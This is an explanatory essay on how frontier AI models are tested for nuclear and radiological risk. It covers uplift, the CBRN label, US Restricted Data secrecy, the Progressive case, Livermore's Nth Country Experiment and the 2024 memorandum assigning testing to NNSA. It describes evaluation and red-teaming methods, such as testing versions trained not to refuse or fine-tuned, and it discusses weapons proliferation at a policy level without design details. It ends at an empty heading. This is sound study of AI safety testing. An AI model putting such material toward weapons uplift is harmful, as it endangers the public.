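# Testing frontier AI models for nuclear risk as a category of its own

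## What nuclear uplift means and why secrecy complicates testing for it

Testing an AI model for nuclear risk means checking whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon, spread radioactive material or damage a nuclear plant. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, usually run these checks before releasing a new one, and government laboratories sometimes run them too. They are part of a larger set of checks for dangerous abilities, most of which concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Some laws, government orders and company policies give nuclear risk a test of its own, while others group it with biology and chemistry or leave it out.

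A nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to get, so good advice alone may do little to help someone build one. Governments also keep many of the correct answers secret, so a company that asks its model about weapon design may have no lawful way to check the reply.

### How developers test for dangerous abilities

The cheapest test is an exam in which the developer gives the model a few hundred questions and a program marks the answers against a key. Red-teaming takes more labour because experts in the field spend hours or days trying to get harmful output from the model, then judge how much of it would have been useful. The most expensive test is a trial in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Testers often use a version of the model that its developer has not trained to refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could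 have answered.

Developers tend to start with the tests that are easiest to run. If a model fails a basic exam, it probably cannot help someone make a weapon, and testing can stop there. Passing is weaker evidence that it can help, because many people who pass chemistry exams could not make a nerve agent.

What the testers want to know in the end is the model's uplift. Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of causing a given harm that comes from using the model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The baseline is what the same people could do without it, with books, a search engine or an older model. As a formula:

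uplift = P(harm, with the model and the other tools) − P(harm, with the other tools alone)

To illustrate uplift, suppose 40 people who have never baked bread get a recipe book and a search engine, and 20 of them also get a chatbot. If 8 of the 20 without the chatbot produce a decent loaf, and 13 of the 20 with it do, the baseline is 40 per cent and the uplift is 25 percentage points. If the comparison group instead had last year's chatbot and 12 of them succeeded, the new chatbot's uplift would be only 5 points, although the chatbot itself had not changed. If nobody had flour, nobody could bake a loaf, and the uplift would be zero however good the advice. A nuclear weapon similarly requires fissile material, either uranium or plutonium. Whether material or knowledge is the bigger obstacle is an old dispute, and the US government ran an experiment on it in the 1960s.

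A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft of the model. In the baking example, the threshold might be "adds 20 points or more to a beginner's chances". The chatbot meets that threshold when compared with the recipe book but falls well short when compared with last year's chatbot, so the result depends partly on the choice of baseline. Real thresholds are vaguer, because developers mostly write them in words, such as "significant" or "meaningful" help, and leave the number to judgment.

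Testers have to measure a proxy for success, such as the quality of a written plan, because they cannot let volunteers finish a nuclear weapon and count how many succeed. They also need a grader who knows what a good plan looks like.

### Four outcomes under one name

"Nuclear risk" may refer to any of four outcomes, and a model could be useless for one and a real help with another.

A state weapons programme could do the most harm but has the least need of a chatbot, because a government can hire physicists and engineers and spend years on the work. A model could still save it time by speeding up calculations, helping with computer code and reducing the number of wasted experiments. There is some evidence for this from the American weapons complex. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, AI models that imitate slower physics simulations already speed up its weapons modelling dramatically,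 and its weapons agency is exploring AI for new materials, design and manufacturing. But those are specialised tools used by people with decades of test data, and a public chatbot provides neither the tools nor the data. A state can also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no company's safeguards reach it.

Most people picture a non-state group building a crude device. The group would have to steal or buy fissile material, since it could not make its own. A model could explain the physics, catch mistakes, or stand in for a specialist the group failed to recruit. It could also help plan the theft, which is a different skill from weapon design and needs a different test.

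A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A small group or even one person could build one, because the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry are much less heavily guarded than weapons material. The likely harm is contamination, fear and a large clean-up bill, with few immediate deaths. A model would mostly help with planning and safe handling, and much of the relevant knowledge is already public.

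Terrorists, a hostile state or a disgruntled employee could sabotage a nuclear plant. The attacker would not have to build anything, and would need to know how a particular site works and who guards it more than they would need nuclear physics. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, consulted experts for *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). They ranked sabotage that causes severe harm and theft of weapons-usable material as the gravest outcomes for civilian nuclear sites. They thought a model might help a saboteur by piecing together scattered public information, refining an attack plan or writing convincing false messages to staff. They also noted that these abilities would be equally useful against other critical infrastructure, so a good test for hacking or general attack planning might catch much of the problem even if it never mentioned nuclear sites.

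American secrecy rules already separate some of these outcomes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials deciding whether nuclear information should be secret consider separately whether it would help "potential adversaries" develop weapons and whether it would help terrorists.

### How CBRN became one label

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and usually describes weapons. In 1948, a United Nations commission grouped these weapons together when it defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus anything later invented with comparable effect. Cold War armies trained troops for "ABC" and later "NBC" defence. The separate R came into common use after the Cold War, as governments began to worry about terrorists with stolen radioactive sources.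 Some agencies also add an E for explosives (CBRNE). The grouping makes sense for soldiers and fire brigades, who respond to all four dangers with protective suits, detectors and decontamination. AI developers took the label from security policy and use it to sort what attackers need, a purpose it was not designed for.

| | Material | Equipment | Harm from one successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
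| Chemical | Industrial chemicals, some under trade controls | A chemical laboratory or plant | Usually local; grows with the quantity |
| Biological | A small sample of a pathogen, which multiplies | A biology laboratory | From a few cases to an epidemic |
| Radiological | A radioactive source from medicine or industry | Little | Few deaths, costly contamination |
| Nuclear | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Large plants to make the material, which in practice only states have | Much of a city |

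The difference between biology and nuclear weapons matters most for testing. Someone with a pathogen sample and a laboratory may lack only skill, which a model can teach. The Frontier Model Forum observed that testers in biology and chemistry can also identify knowledge that is dangerous by itself. Its experts found such knowledge harder to identify in the nuclear field, because the main bottleneck there is access to guarded material.

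A joint threshold can hide whether a model helps with nuclear weapons in particular. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model gives serious help with "CBRN weapons", the model can cross the threshold on biology alone, and readers of the announcement won't learn whether it can help build a nuclear bomb. There is still a practical argument for grouping the risks. A filter that screens conversations about nerve agents can also screen for bomb design, and a company that has built such a filter may not care much which category of weapon triggered it.

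### Restricted Data and the missing answer key

Restricted Data is the American legal category for nuclear secrets. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List*, an Energy Department booklet for people who handle documents containing such secrets, explains that Congress wanted extraordinary measures to slow the spread of nuclear weapons after the Second World War because they seemed so different from all others. The Atomic Energy Act defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (roughly, fissile material), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since declassified or moved to another category.

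Most government secrets become classified when an official decides that a document needs protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, however, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified until the Energy Department's classification director rules on it, so lawyers call it "born secret". This can include a private person's own work, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can declare such work Restricted Data, in writing. That requirement fits a little awkwardly with the idea that information is secret from birth. The director also cannot classify new information if he or she has significant doubt about whether it needs protection.

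The starting presumptions treat basic physics, the ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium, civilian power reactors, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general accounts of how plants make nuclear material as open. They treat detailed weapon designs and the critical steps of material production as secret. A company can therefore easily write an exam on what a physics student might learn, but it cannot test the secret material, where uplift would matter most. Combinations of open facts can also be secret. A trained official, called a classifier, may mark a document secret because several unclassified facts in it, combined in a certain way, add up to a classified statement. That rule was not written with chatbots in mind, but combining scattered facts on request is a large part of what they do.

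To write an exam hard enough to distinguish real knowledge of weapon design from bluffing, a company needs the right answers. The US government issues permits that let private firms see Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) limits them to civil uses of atomic energy and excludes anything on weapon design, as well as everything Top Secret. Companies organised outside the United States cannot apply, and each employee of a company with a permit still needs a personal clearance. An official or contractor who gave a company the answers without authorisation would commit a crime under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

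The company could try to write an answer key from published sources, but it would need someone to check it. The people able to do so have access to Restricted Data, and they must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, since even marking an answer correct would reveal the secret. If the key were correct, it would probably be Restricted Data itself, and the Energy Department would have to review it before the company published any of it.

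The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* allows life imprisonment for someone who passes such data on with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. Having the data is not an offence under that section, but a company can hardly use an answer key without sharing it among staff and outside experts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on whether the government could classify AI research, points out that prosecutions are rare, partly because a public trial may expose more secrets. The government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for giving Israel documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. An AI company that wrote a quiz in good faith would be unlikely to face charges, but it would have little reason to take the risk.

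The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a deregulation measure, sets the classification and permit rules to expire on July 13, 2031 unless the department extends them. The Act, including its definition and penalties, would remain in force.

### The Progressive case

Only one court case has tested how far the rule reaches into private work. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The trial judge, Robert Warren (1979), recounted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that an editor sent the text to the Energy Department in February 1979 and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, the government sued, and in March Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the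 disputed passages.

Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that it could censor even public facts once someone had combined them into something dangerous enough. Warren accepted much of this argument, giving weight to Morland's skill in picking out relevant facts and guessing well where he lacked them. But he also found that the article contained ideas absent from the public literature, relying partly on a statement by the physicist Hans Bethe. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the government could censor a text made up entirely of published facts, which is the case closest to a language model's answer.

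Much of Warren's reasoning concerns what is now called uplift. The magazine argued that other countries already had the information or could get it without the article. Warren replied that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American one. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide and found no danger from a lone builder, because such a weapon takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of capable scientists. He worried instead that the article might allow "a medium size nation to move faster" by helping it avoid dead ends, which is uplift to a state, measured in time saved.

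The injunction delayed the magazine's article for some months but did not keep the information secret. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes how the case ended. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up, the appeals court lifted the injunction, and the article came out in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether the government may claim a private person's own deductions as secrets.

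### Whose job is the test?

If a company cannot hold the answers needed to grade a test, the government can hold them and grade it instead. Two US agencies might do this. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, has staff and laboratories that already work with Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy, NNSA leads the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, a role that a 2024 presidential memorandum assigned to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has extensive expertise in AI but does not specialize in nuclear weapons.

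Whether nuclear risk needs its own test or its own testers depends on the threat. The case for special testers is strongest for weapon design, because only people with clearances can judge whether a model's answers are correct. The case for a special test is weaker if would-be bomb makers lack stolen material rather than advice. A company can test its model on radiological weapons largely without outside help, because a device made with a radioactive source from a hospital involves little or no Restricted Data. For sabotage, the important secrets are the security arrangements of particular plants, which a weapons laboratory may know no better than the company does.

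## The Nth Country Experiment and what stops a would-be bomb maker

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear bomb from public information alone, in a project called the Nth Country Experiment. American analysts had earlier tried to guess which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. When France became the fourth in 1960, they began to write about the "Nth country" because nobody could say how many more would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. If public information was enough to design a bomb, keeping designs secret would do little to slow the spread.

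The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, has published the papers the government has released on the experiment. The papers have large gaps but show how the experiment worked.

### Three physicists and the open literature

The two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had just finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons work. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Their assignment was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive force, so that even a few such weapons would give a small country real influence in its foreign relations.

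The participants could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they could not use classified information. They still needed security clearances because their own design ideas would be Restricted Data.

A committee of laboratory staff followed the work. The physicists could communicate with the committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a surprised look would reveal to the physicists whether they were on the right track. People who test AI models today similarly worry about graders who give hints.

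The managers expected the project to last a year. Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966 and put their design through a "hypothetical test" on paper in April 1967. The work took about three person-years. The physicists wrote that they could have finished much sooner if they had chosen the easier of the two basic kinds of fission bomb. They chose the harder kind because they thought it had more potential for a country that wanted to develop its weapons further, and because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, considered this a logical choice for a scientist, but pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

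Nobody made any fissile material or built any part of the weapon. An appendix to the report estimated that the plants to make the material would cost $60 million at the prices of the time, plus $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people. It described producing the material as the major expense of the programme.

### Would the bomb have worked?

The officials involved thought the experiment had succeeded. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, said so when he introduced the classified briefings that Dobson and Selden gave around the government. A State Department notice for one briefing called the design "workable". Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

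The evidence behind that verdict is still secret. The Energy Department released the main report in the 1990s and has since released another on the briefings, but its reviewers removed most of both. They cut the main conclusions, the list of public sources the physicists had used, the chronology and nearly all of the design. The Archive has appealed against the cuts in the briefing report.

The uncensored parts of the technical review are less flattering than Frank's remark. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed to a few sentences showing that Livermore's own calculations, made with secret computer programs, disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that the reviewers thought confidence in the expected explosive force was unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that there is no evidence that the design was either a success or a failure. He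 guessed that it would have produced a few kilotons at most, well below the Hiroshima bomb.

The documents published in 2025 weaken his argument somewhat, because they show that people other than the designers called the result a success. But they don't include the criteria for success. A bomb that exploded with much less force than its designers predicted might still have passed as "credible", but it might not have been what a small country's army would want.

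### The experiment as an uplift study

The experiment measured what a small team could do with a library and a computer, which in AI testing would be called a baseline. It had no second team with better tools for comparison. The graders were weapons designers with access to secret information, so they could check the team's work against it.

The experiment tested only one team. Its success shows that the task was possible for such a team, but is very weak evidence of how often similar teams would succeed. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 per cent.

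The team was also unusually good. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not. He put the three men in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and said the laboratory had chosen them partly for their ability to do independent research. The more likely a team is to succeed without help, the less a chatbot could add. If a team like theirs already had a 90 per cent chance of producing a credible design, no model could raise it by more than 10 percentage points. If an average team's chance were 20 per cent, a model could in principle add up to 80 points. The experiment cannot rule out the second case, because nobody tried it with an average team.

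The experiment is a poor guide to terrorism because terrorists would be worse placed than its participants in some ways and better placed in others. Few terrorist groups have three physicists of that quality and the use of a weapons laboratory's computers. On the other hand, as Wellerstein noted, a terrorist group might be satisfied with a much smaller explosion than a government would, and it would have little reason to choose the harder design. The public literature has also grown since 1967, and ordinary computers are far better, so any given team could probably get further today.

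Even a perfect design is only one step toward a weapon. Whether design knowledge matters depends on how hard the other steps are, and scholars have disagreed about that for decades.

### The case that material is the main obstacle

In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006), Bunn and Wier gave the best-known argument that a lack of fissile material stops terrorists from building a bomb. They cited a 1998 Defense Department estimate that 90 per cent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon lies in producing the material, and thought it almost inconceivable that a terrorist group could produce it alone.

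Bunn and Wier saw little reason to be confident that a group would fail once it had stolen or bought enough material. One sceptic had argued that if Iraq could not build a bomb with all its money and experts, a small group would hardly do better. Bunn and Wier replied that Iraq had spent its billions trying to produce the material, which a group with stolen material would not need to do. They also said that sceptics tended to have in mind a military weapon, which must be safe, reliable and small enough for a missile or an aircraft. A terrorist group could accept a crude device that was none of these.

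In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress and had access to classified information, concluded that a small group without such access could possibly design and build a crude nuclear device. In November 2001 the CIA judged that there was a real possibility of al-Qaeda developing one.

Their experimental evidence is weaker than these assessments. They presented the Nth Country design as workable without mentioning the reviewers' doubts, which most readers had no way to check. They also cited a Princeton student who designed a bomb for a paper in 1977 and got an A, but nobody tested that design either. Their last example came from Senator Joseph Biden, who had asked the government's weapons laboratories whether terrorists with nuclear material could make a bomb. The laboratories built a device whose non-nuclear parts could all be bought legally, and brought it into a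 secure Senate hearing room. This shows that the parts were easy to buy, but not that amateurs could have put them together, since professionals built the device.

Other scholars thought the danger was smaller. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 review essay in the *Journal of Conflict Studies*, argued that the threat of a home-made terrorist bomb was greatly exaggerated but should not be dismissed. Bunn and Wier themselves called a nuclear attack one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but they claimed that most of the difficulty comes before the group has the material.

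### The case that skill is scarce

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi asked instead whether the world could ever forget how to make the bomb. They argued that it partly could, because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of this as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People learn it by practice or from someone who already has it. In a newspaper article making the same argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

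Their main evidence is how long countries took to copy a bomb when they had the plans. In 1945, a spy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American bombs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of one. The Soviet programme had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain, which had its own scientists at Los Alamos during the war, also took longer than the original project.

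The four years the Soviet Union took do not measure how long it takes to acquire bomb-making skill, because the country also had to build an entire industry to make the material while recovering from the war. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) describes a case without this complication. When the United States opened Livermore as its second weapons laboratory in 1952, the designers there were trained professionals with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Even so, their first two test devices fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower it stood on. They had tried new kinds of design, which explains part of the failure. Twelve years later, Livermore started the Nth Country Experiment to see what newcomers could do without the secret documents.

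Frank, who ran the briefings on the Nth Country Experiment, told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding. He seems to have seen no contradiction between this view and the experiment's result. His young physicists had produced a design that a machine shop could apparently have worked from, but they had not done any of the work that teaches people what goes wrong.

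Dennis expected a lack of tacit knowledge to cause more early failures, raise the cost and lengthen the time to a working weapon, but not to stop a weapons programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly conceded that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device "put together reasonably quickly by those prepared to take short cuts". Bunn and Wier were writing about that kind of device. So the two sides contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, and the remaining disagreement is about how much trouble a group would have after it got the material.

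### Aum Shinrikyo, Iraq and Pakistan

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted nuclear weapons and had plenty of money and trained scientists. It looked for uranium on a sheep station it had bought in Western Australia, and reportedly tried to find a finished weapon in Russia. Bunn and Wier counted Aum and al-Qaeda as the two most capable and best-funded terrorist groups to have pursued the bomb. They found no sign in the sketchy information available that either group had put together the necessary capabilities.

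Aum's failure fits the view that material is the first obstacle. Natural uranium from a mine would not have been enough, because turning it into weapons material takes the kind of plant that Bunn and Wier thought beyond any terrorist group. But the cult never reached the stage of building a device, so we cannot infer from its failure whether it had the skill. Al-Qaeda's work on nerve gas may be better evidence about skill, because the ingredients are much easier to get than fissile material. Bunn and Wier reported that al-Qaeda considered its attempt to rely on its own expertise there a waste of effort and money.

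Both sides cite Iraq as evidence. Before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had bought much of the equipment it wanted from abroad. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that it still needed time to learn how to operate this equipment, and that by the end of the war it had unsolved problems in both producing the material and designing a weapon. Bunn and Wier used the same programme to show that producing the material is the expensive part. These readings are compatible because a state that makes its own material needs thousands of hours of skilled engineering. Its shortage of material is therefore largely a shortage of skill, whereas a terrorist group would mostly have to get past guards to obtain material.

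Pakistan is harder for Bunn and Wier to explain. According to news reports that Dennis cited with some caution, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis found that this did little to speed up the Pakistani programme, whose staff still had to learn how to build the weapon. If the reports are right, a government with plans and material was still years from a bomb. Bunn and Wier could answer that Pakistan wanted dependable military weapons and that a crude device would have taken less time. That is plausible, but it can't be checked against a real case because no known group has ever had the material and tried to build one.

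### What this means for AI models

A chatbot that recites published bomb physics gives little help to a team like Livermore's, which could find the physics in a library in the 1960s. It gives even less to a group without fissile material. Such a group would gain more from help getting the material, which is why *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) proposed first finding out whether models help with theft and sabotage.

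A person learning a practical skill makes mistakes, and an experienced colleague can often see what went wrong and suggest what to try next. If a model could do some of this coaching, rather than only recite written information, it would supply part of the knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought documents could not convey. States would benefit most, since they have the workshops, staff and time to practise.

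*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) suggests that language models could guide less experienced staff through stages of a weapons programme, including the production of material, and so reduce the need for rare experts. Allison and Herzog did not expect a lack of commercial interest in bomb-making to hold this back, because developers can sell models with general skill in mathematics, programming and science, and some of that skill is useful for weapons.

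To think through the consequences, they defined a "Relative Advantage Index":

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P(t) is how well a country can hide a weapons programme at time t, and D(t) is how well the rest of the world can detect one. In the model, P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30 and detection is ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, as commercial technology improves. D rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, as they did when inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If P overtakes D, a secret programme becomes more likely to succeed.

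The index's starting values and growth rates are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog presented it as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. It shows what would follow if AI improved concealment quickly, but it offers no evidence that AI does. They also discussed Montgomery's sceptical suggestion in 2025 that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they had with earlier equipment. They replied that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who know how to use it, and compared this to the hobby drone racers who became the core of Ukraine's military drone operations. The comparison answers the worry about adopting AI, but it gives less support to the claim about tacit knowledge, because the racers had already practised the skill the army needed, while using chatbots gives no practice in metalwork.

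Another reason for doubt is that models learn from data. For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), Bajema and Zarka spent a year collecting expert views on AI and weapons of mass destruction through interviews, a survey and a workshop. They stressed that today's AI can directly affect a part of weapons work only if someone has turned that part into data or automated it with machines. The most useful nuclear data come from real tests, and states keep them secret. Dennis noted that between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests served to check whether the designers' computer programs predicted accurately. A public model has no such test data to learn from, so its advice on a new design could be confident and wrong, and the user could not easily tell.

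Bajema and Zarka described AI's overall effect to date as evolution and headed their outlook on nuclear weapons "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". In their view, AI mainly helps those who could already build a bomb to do it with less effort. Their evidence is expert judgment from 2025 or earlier, with no measurements of what people achieved with a model, and models have improved since. Still, their view is consistent with what the older cases suggest about who would benefit.

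A model can also be dangerous by saving a country time. Dennis argued that the time a country needs to acquire tacit knowledge gives other governments a chance to notice and respond. A model that shortened the learning would leave them less time, much as Judge Warren feared *The Progressive*'s article would help a medium-sized country move faster. The formula for uplift measures this only if it includes a deadline. Suppose a determined state would get a bomb in ten years without a model and in eight with one. The measured uplift is zero if the formula counts only whether the state eventually gets a bomb, but the model raises the state's chance of getting one within nine years from zero to 100%.

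Dennis listed metallurgy, electronics and experimental physics among the fields in which a programme needs practical experience before it starts, and all three have large civilian industries. A company could test whether its model helps beginners with ordinary laboratory and workshop problems without touching Restricted Data. It would have trouble deciding how to respond to a high score, though, because legitimate engineers would pay for a model with the same abilities.

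## The 2024 US memorandum that gave nuclear testing to the Energy Department

In October 2024, the United States made nuclear risk an exception in its plans for testing AI models. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) put the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in charge of the government's unclassified tests of frontier models before release. It listed hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the ability of models to act on their own as subjects for these tests. The institute could add other risks, "not including nuclear risk", which the memorandum assigned to the Energy Department. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, but part of what officials set up under it is still running.

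### From a shared job to a separate one

An earlier order, Executive Order 14110, covered nuclear risk alongside other dangers and did not assign nuclear testing to a single agency. The order, which Biden signed in October 2023, required the Energy Department to develop tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to infrastructure and energy supplies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, had to write guidelines and benchmarks for harmful abilities, for which the order gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. NIST also had to work with the Energy Department to provide places to run tests.

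The same order called for a memorandum on AI and national security. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, its purpose was to guide the government's own use of AI and to address its use by adversaries. The division of testing takes up one subsection of a long document:

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
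|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency, within 120 days |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | No agency yet; a plan within 210 days and an Energy Department pilot project within 270 |
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | NNSA, within 120 days |

The last row slightly simplifies the memorandum. Biden excluded only "nuclear risk" from the institute's tests, so the institute could arguably have run an unclassified test on radiological weapons. But the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after the memorandum, announced that NNSA would lead the government's testing for both nuclear and radiological risks.

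Classified tests for biology and chemistry were much further off. The agencies first had to work out how to keep others from mistaking the tests for "offensive capability development". Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so a secret government project on how to make them would look suspicious even if it existed only to test an AI model. The United States openly keeps a nuclear arsenal and employs people to design and maintain it, which made a classified nuclear test easier to set up.

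### What NNSA had to build

Biden gave the department 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to "seek to develop" a way of testing models quickly and systematically. NNSA needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests involving Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats. It had to write automated tests and update them regularly, so that it could check each new model without assembling a panel of experts. It also had to build an interface for human red-teamers to work with a model on questions that automated tests would miss.

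NNSA also had to make the technical and legal arrangements for moving models into its facilities, whether they were the government's own models, open-weight models (which anyone can download) or companies' private models. The private models are probably the hardest, because a company guards the files that make up its best model as its most valuable property. It would have to let the government run those files on classified computers that most of its own staff could not use.

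By day 180, NNSA was supposed to be able to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It would test the model as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can improve performance on a particular subject. Testing the fine-tuned version gives a better idea of what a capable government could get out of a stolen or freely downloadable model. The 30 days began only when NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level", so time spent negotiating for the model and installing it did not count.

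The department then had another 30 days to share its results with the institute. If they showed a serious danger to the public, the institute would tell the developer, because Biden had made it the main contact for AI companies. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* quoted an official who called it the companies' "primary port of call". If a model reached NNSA on March 1, the institute might not hear about a problem until April 30. The company could release the model in the meantime, because the testing was voluntary.

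Finally, the department had to send the President an assessment within 270 days and then at least once a year, summarising each evaluation, recommending any corrective action and stating whether the testing methods were good enough. Biden did not set a capability threshold for nuclear risk or any of the other dangers, and left the nuclear testers to judge how much help from a model was too much.

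### Does secrecy justify the exception?

The subsection on testing does not explain why nuclear risk needed different treatment, but its references to Restricted Data and the Atomic Energy Act suggest that secrecy was a large part of the reason. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the same argument when it announced in August 2025 that it was working with NNSA. It said that the sensitivity of weapons information made testing "challenging for a private company acting alone", as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported.

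But hacking involves secrets too, and there Biden gave the open tests to the institute and the classified ones to the National Security Agency. He could have divided nuclear testing the same way, with the institute testing knowledge of physics and NNSA testing weapon design. The difference may be that Restricted Data is secret from its creation. A good answer about a software flaw would give the institute a finding to pass on, whereas a good answer about a bomb might leave a nuclear secret on an ordinary office computer, with nobody there able to recognise it. The law on this is unsettled, so a government office has good reason to avoid becoming the test case.

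Secrecy is therefore a good reason to have separate testers for weapon design, though hardly for radiological weapons. It doesn't require a separate uplift threshold, since a grader with a clearance can apply a joint threshold for all CBRN weapons. But it does mean testing for disclosure as well as uplift. Biden asked the department to recommend whatever was necessary to prevent unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data, and a model can disclose a secret without helping anyone. Suppose a model revealed a secret detail of an old warhead to a group that had no uranium. This would be a serious matter under the law, but the group would be no closer to a bomb. Another model might use only public information to help the group plan a theft of uranium, which would be uplift without disclosure. A test built around Restricted Data would catch the warhead disclosure but could easily miss the help with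 the theft.

### Expertise that the government can lend

Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA when the memorandum came out, cited the Energy Department's expertise, calling the department "unique among federal agencies" in how it combines science with national security and pointing to the technical power of its laboratories. Celeste Maloy, a congresswoman who has proposed a programme to test AI for nuclear risks, likewise said in KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* that the national laboratories already have the world's leading nuclear security experts.

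The Nth Country Experiment supports them on weapon design. Livermore's reviewers could check the young physicists' figures against the results of secret computer programs, and two of the figures didn't match. A good physicist from outside the weapons laboratories might have accepted both. In biology, by contrast, universities and companies employ many people who could judge whether a plan for growing a pathogen would work, so the institute could hire some of them.

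Still, a weapons designer can grade answers without running the whole test. The institute knew more about testing AI models, including how to get the best performance out of them, and could have borrowed designers from the laboratories. The government set up a way to do this within a month. The institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. They planned to develop tests together and hold joint red-teaming exercises on subjects including "radiological and nuclear security".

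The institute could not lead nuclear testing, but it chaired the group in which agencies would discuss it. A joint group can be useful because people planning an attack could ask the same model about stealing material, hacking a guard's computer and building a device, and testers who each saw only one part of this might underestimate the whole. The arrangement also shows that the need for expertise mostly justifies separate graders, who can work inside a joint programme. Specialists may be the only people who can say which kinds of help matter, but they could advise on either a joint threshold or a separate one.

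### The scale of the harm

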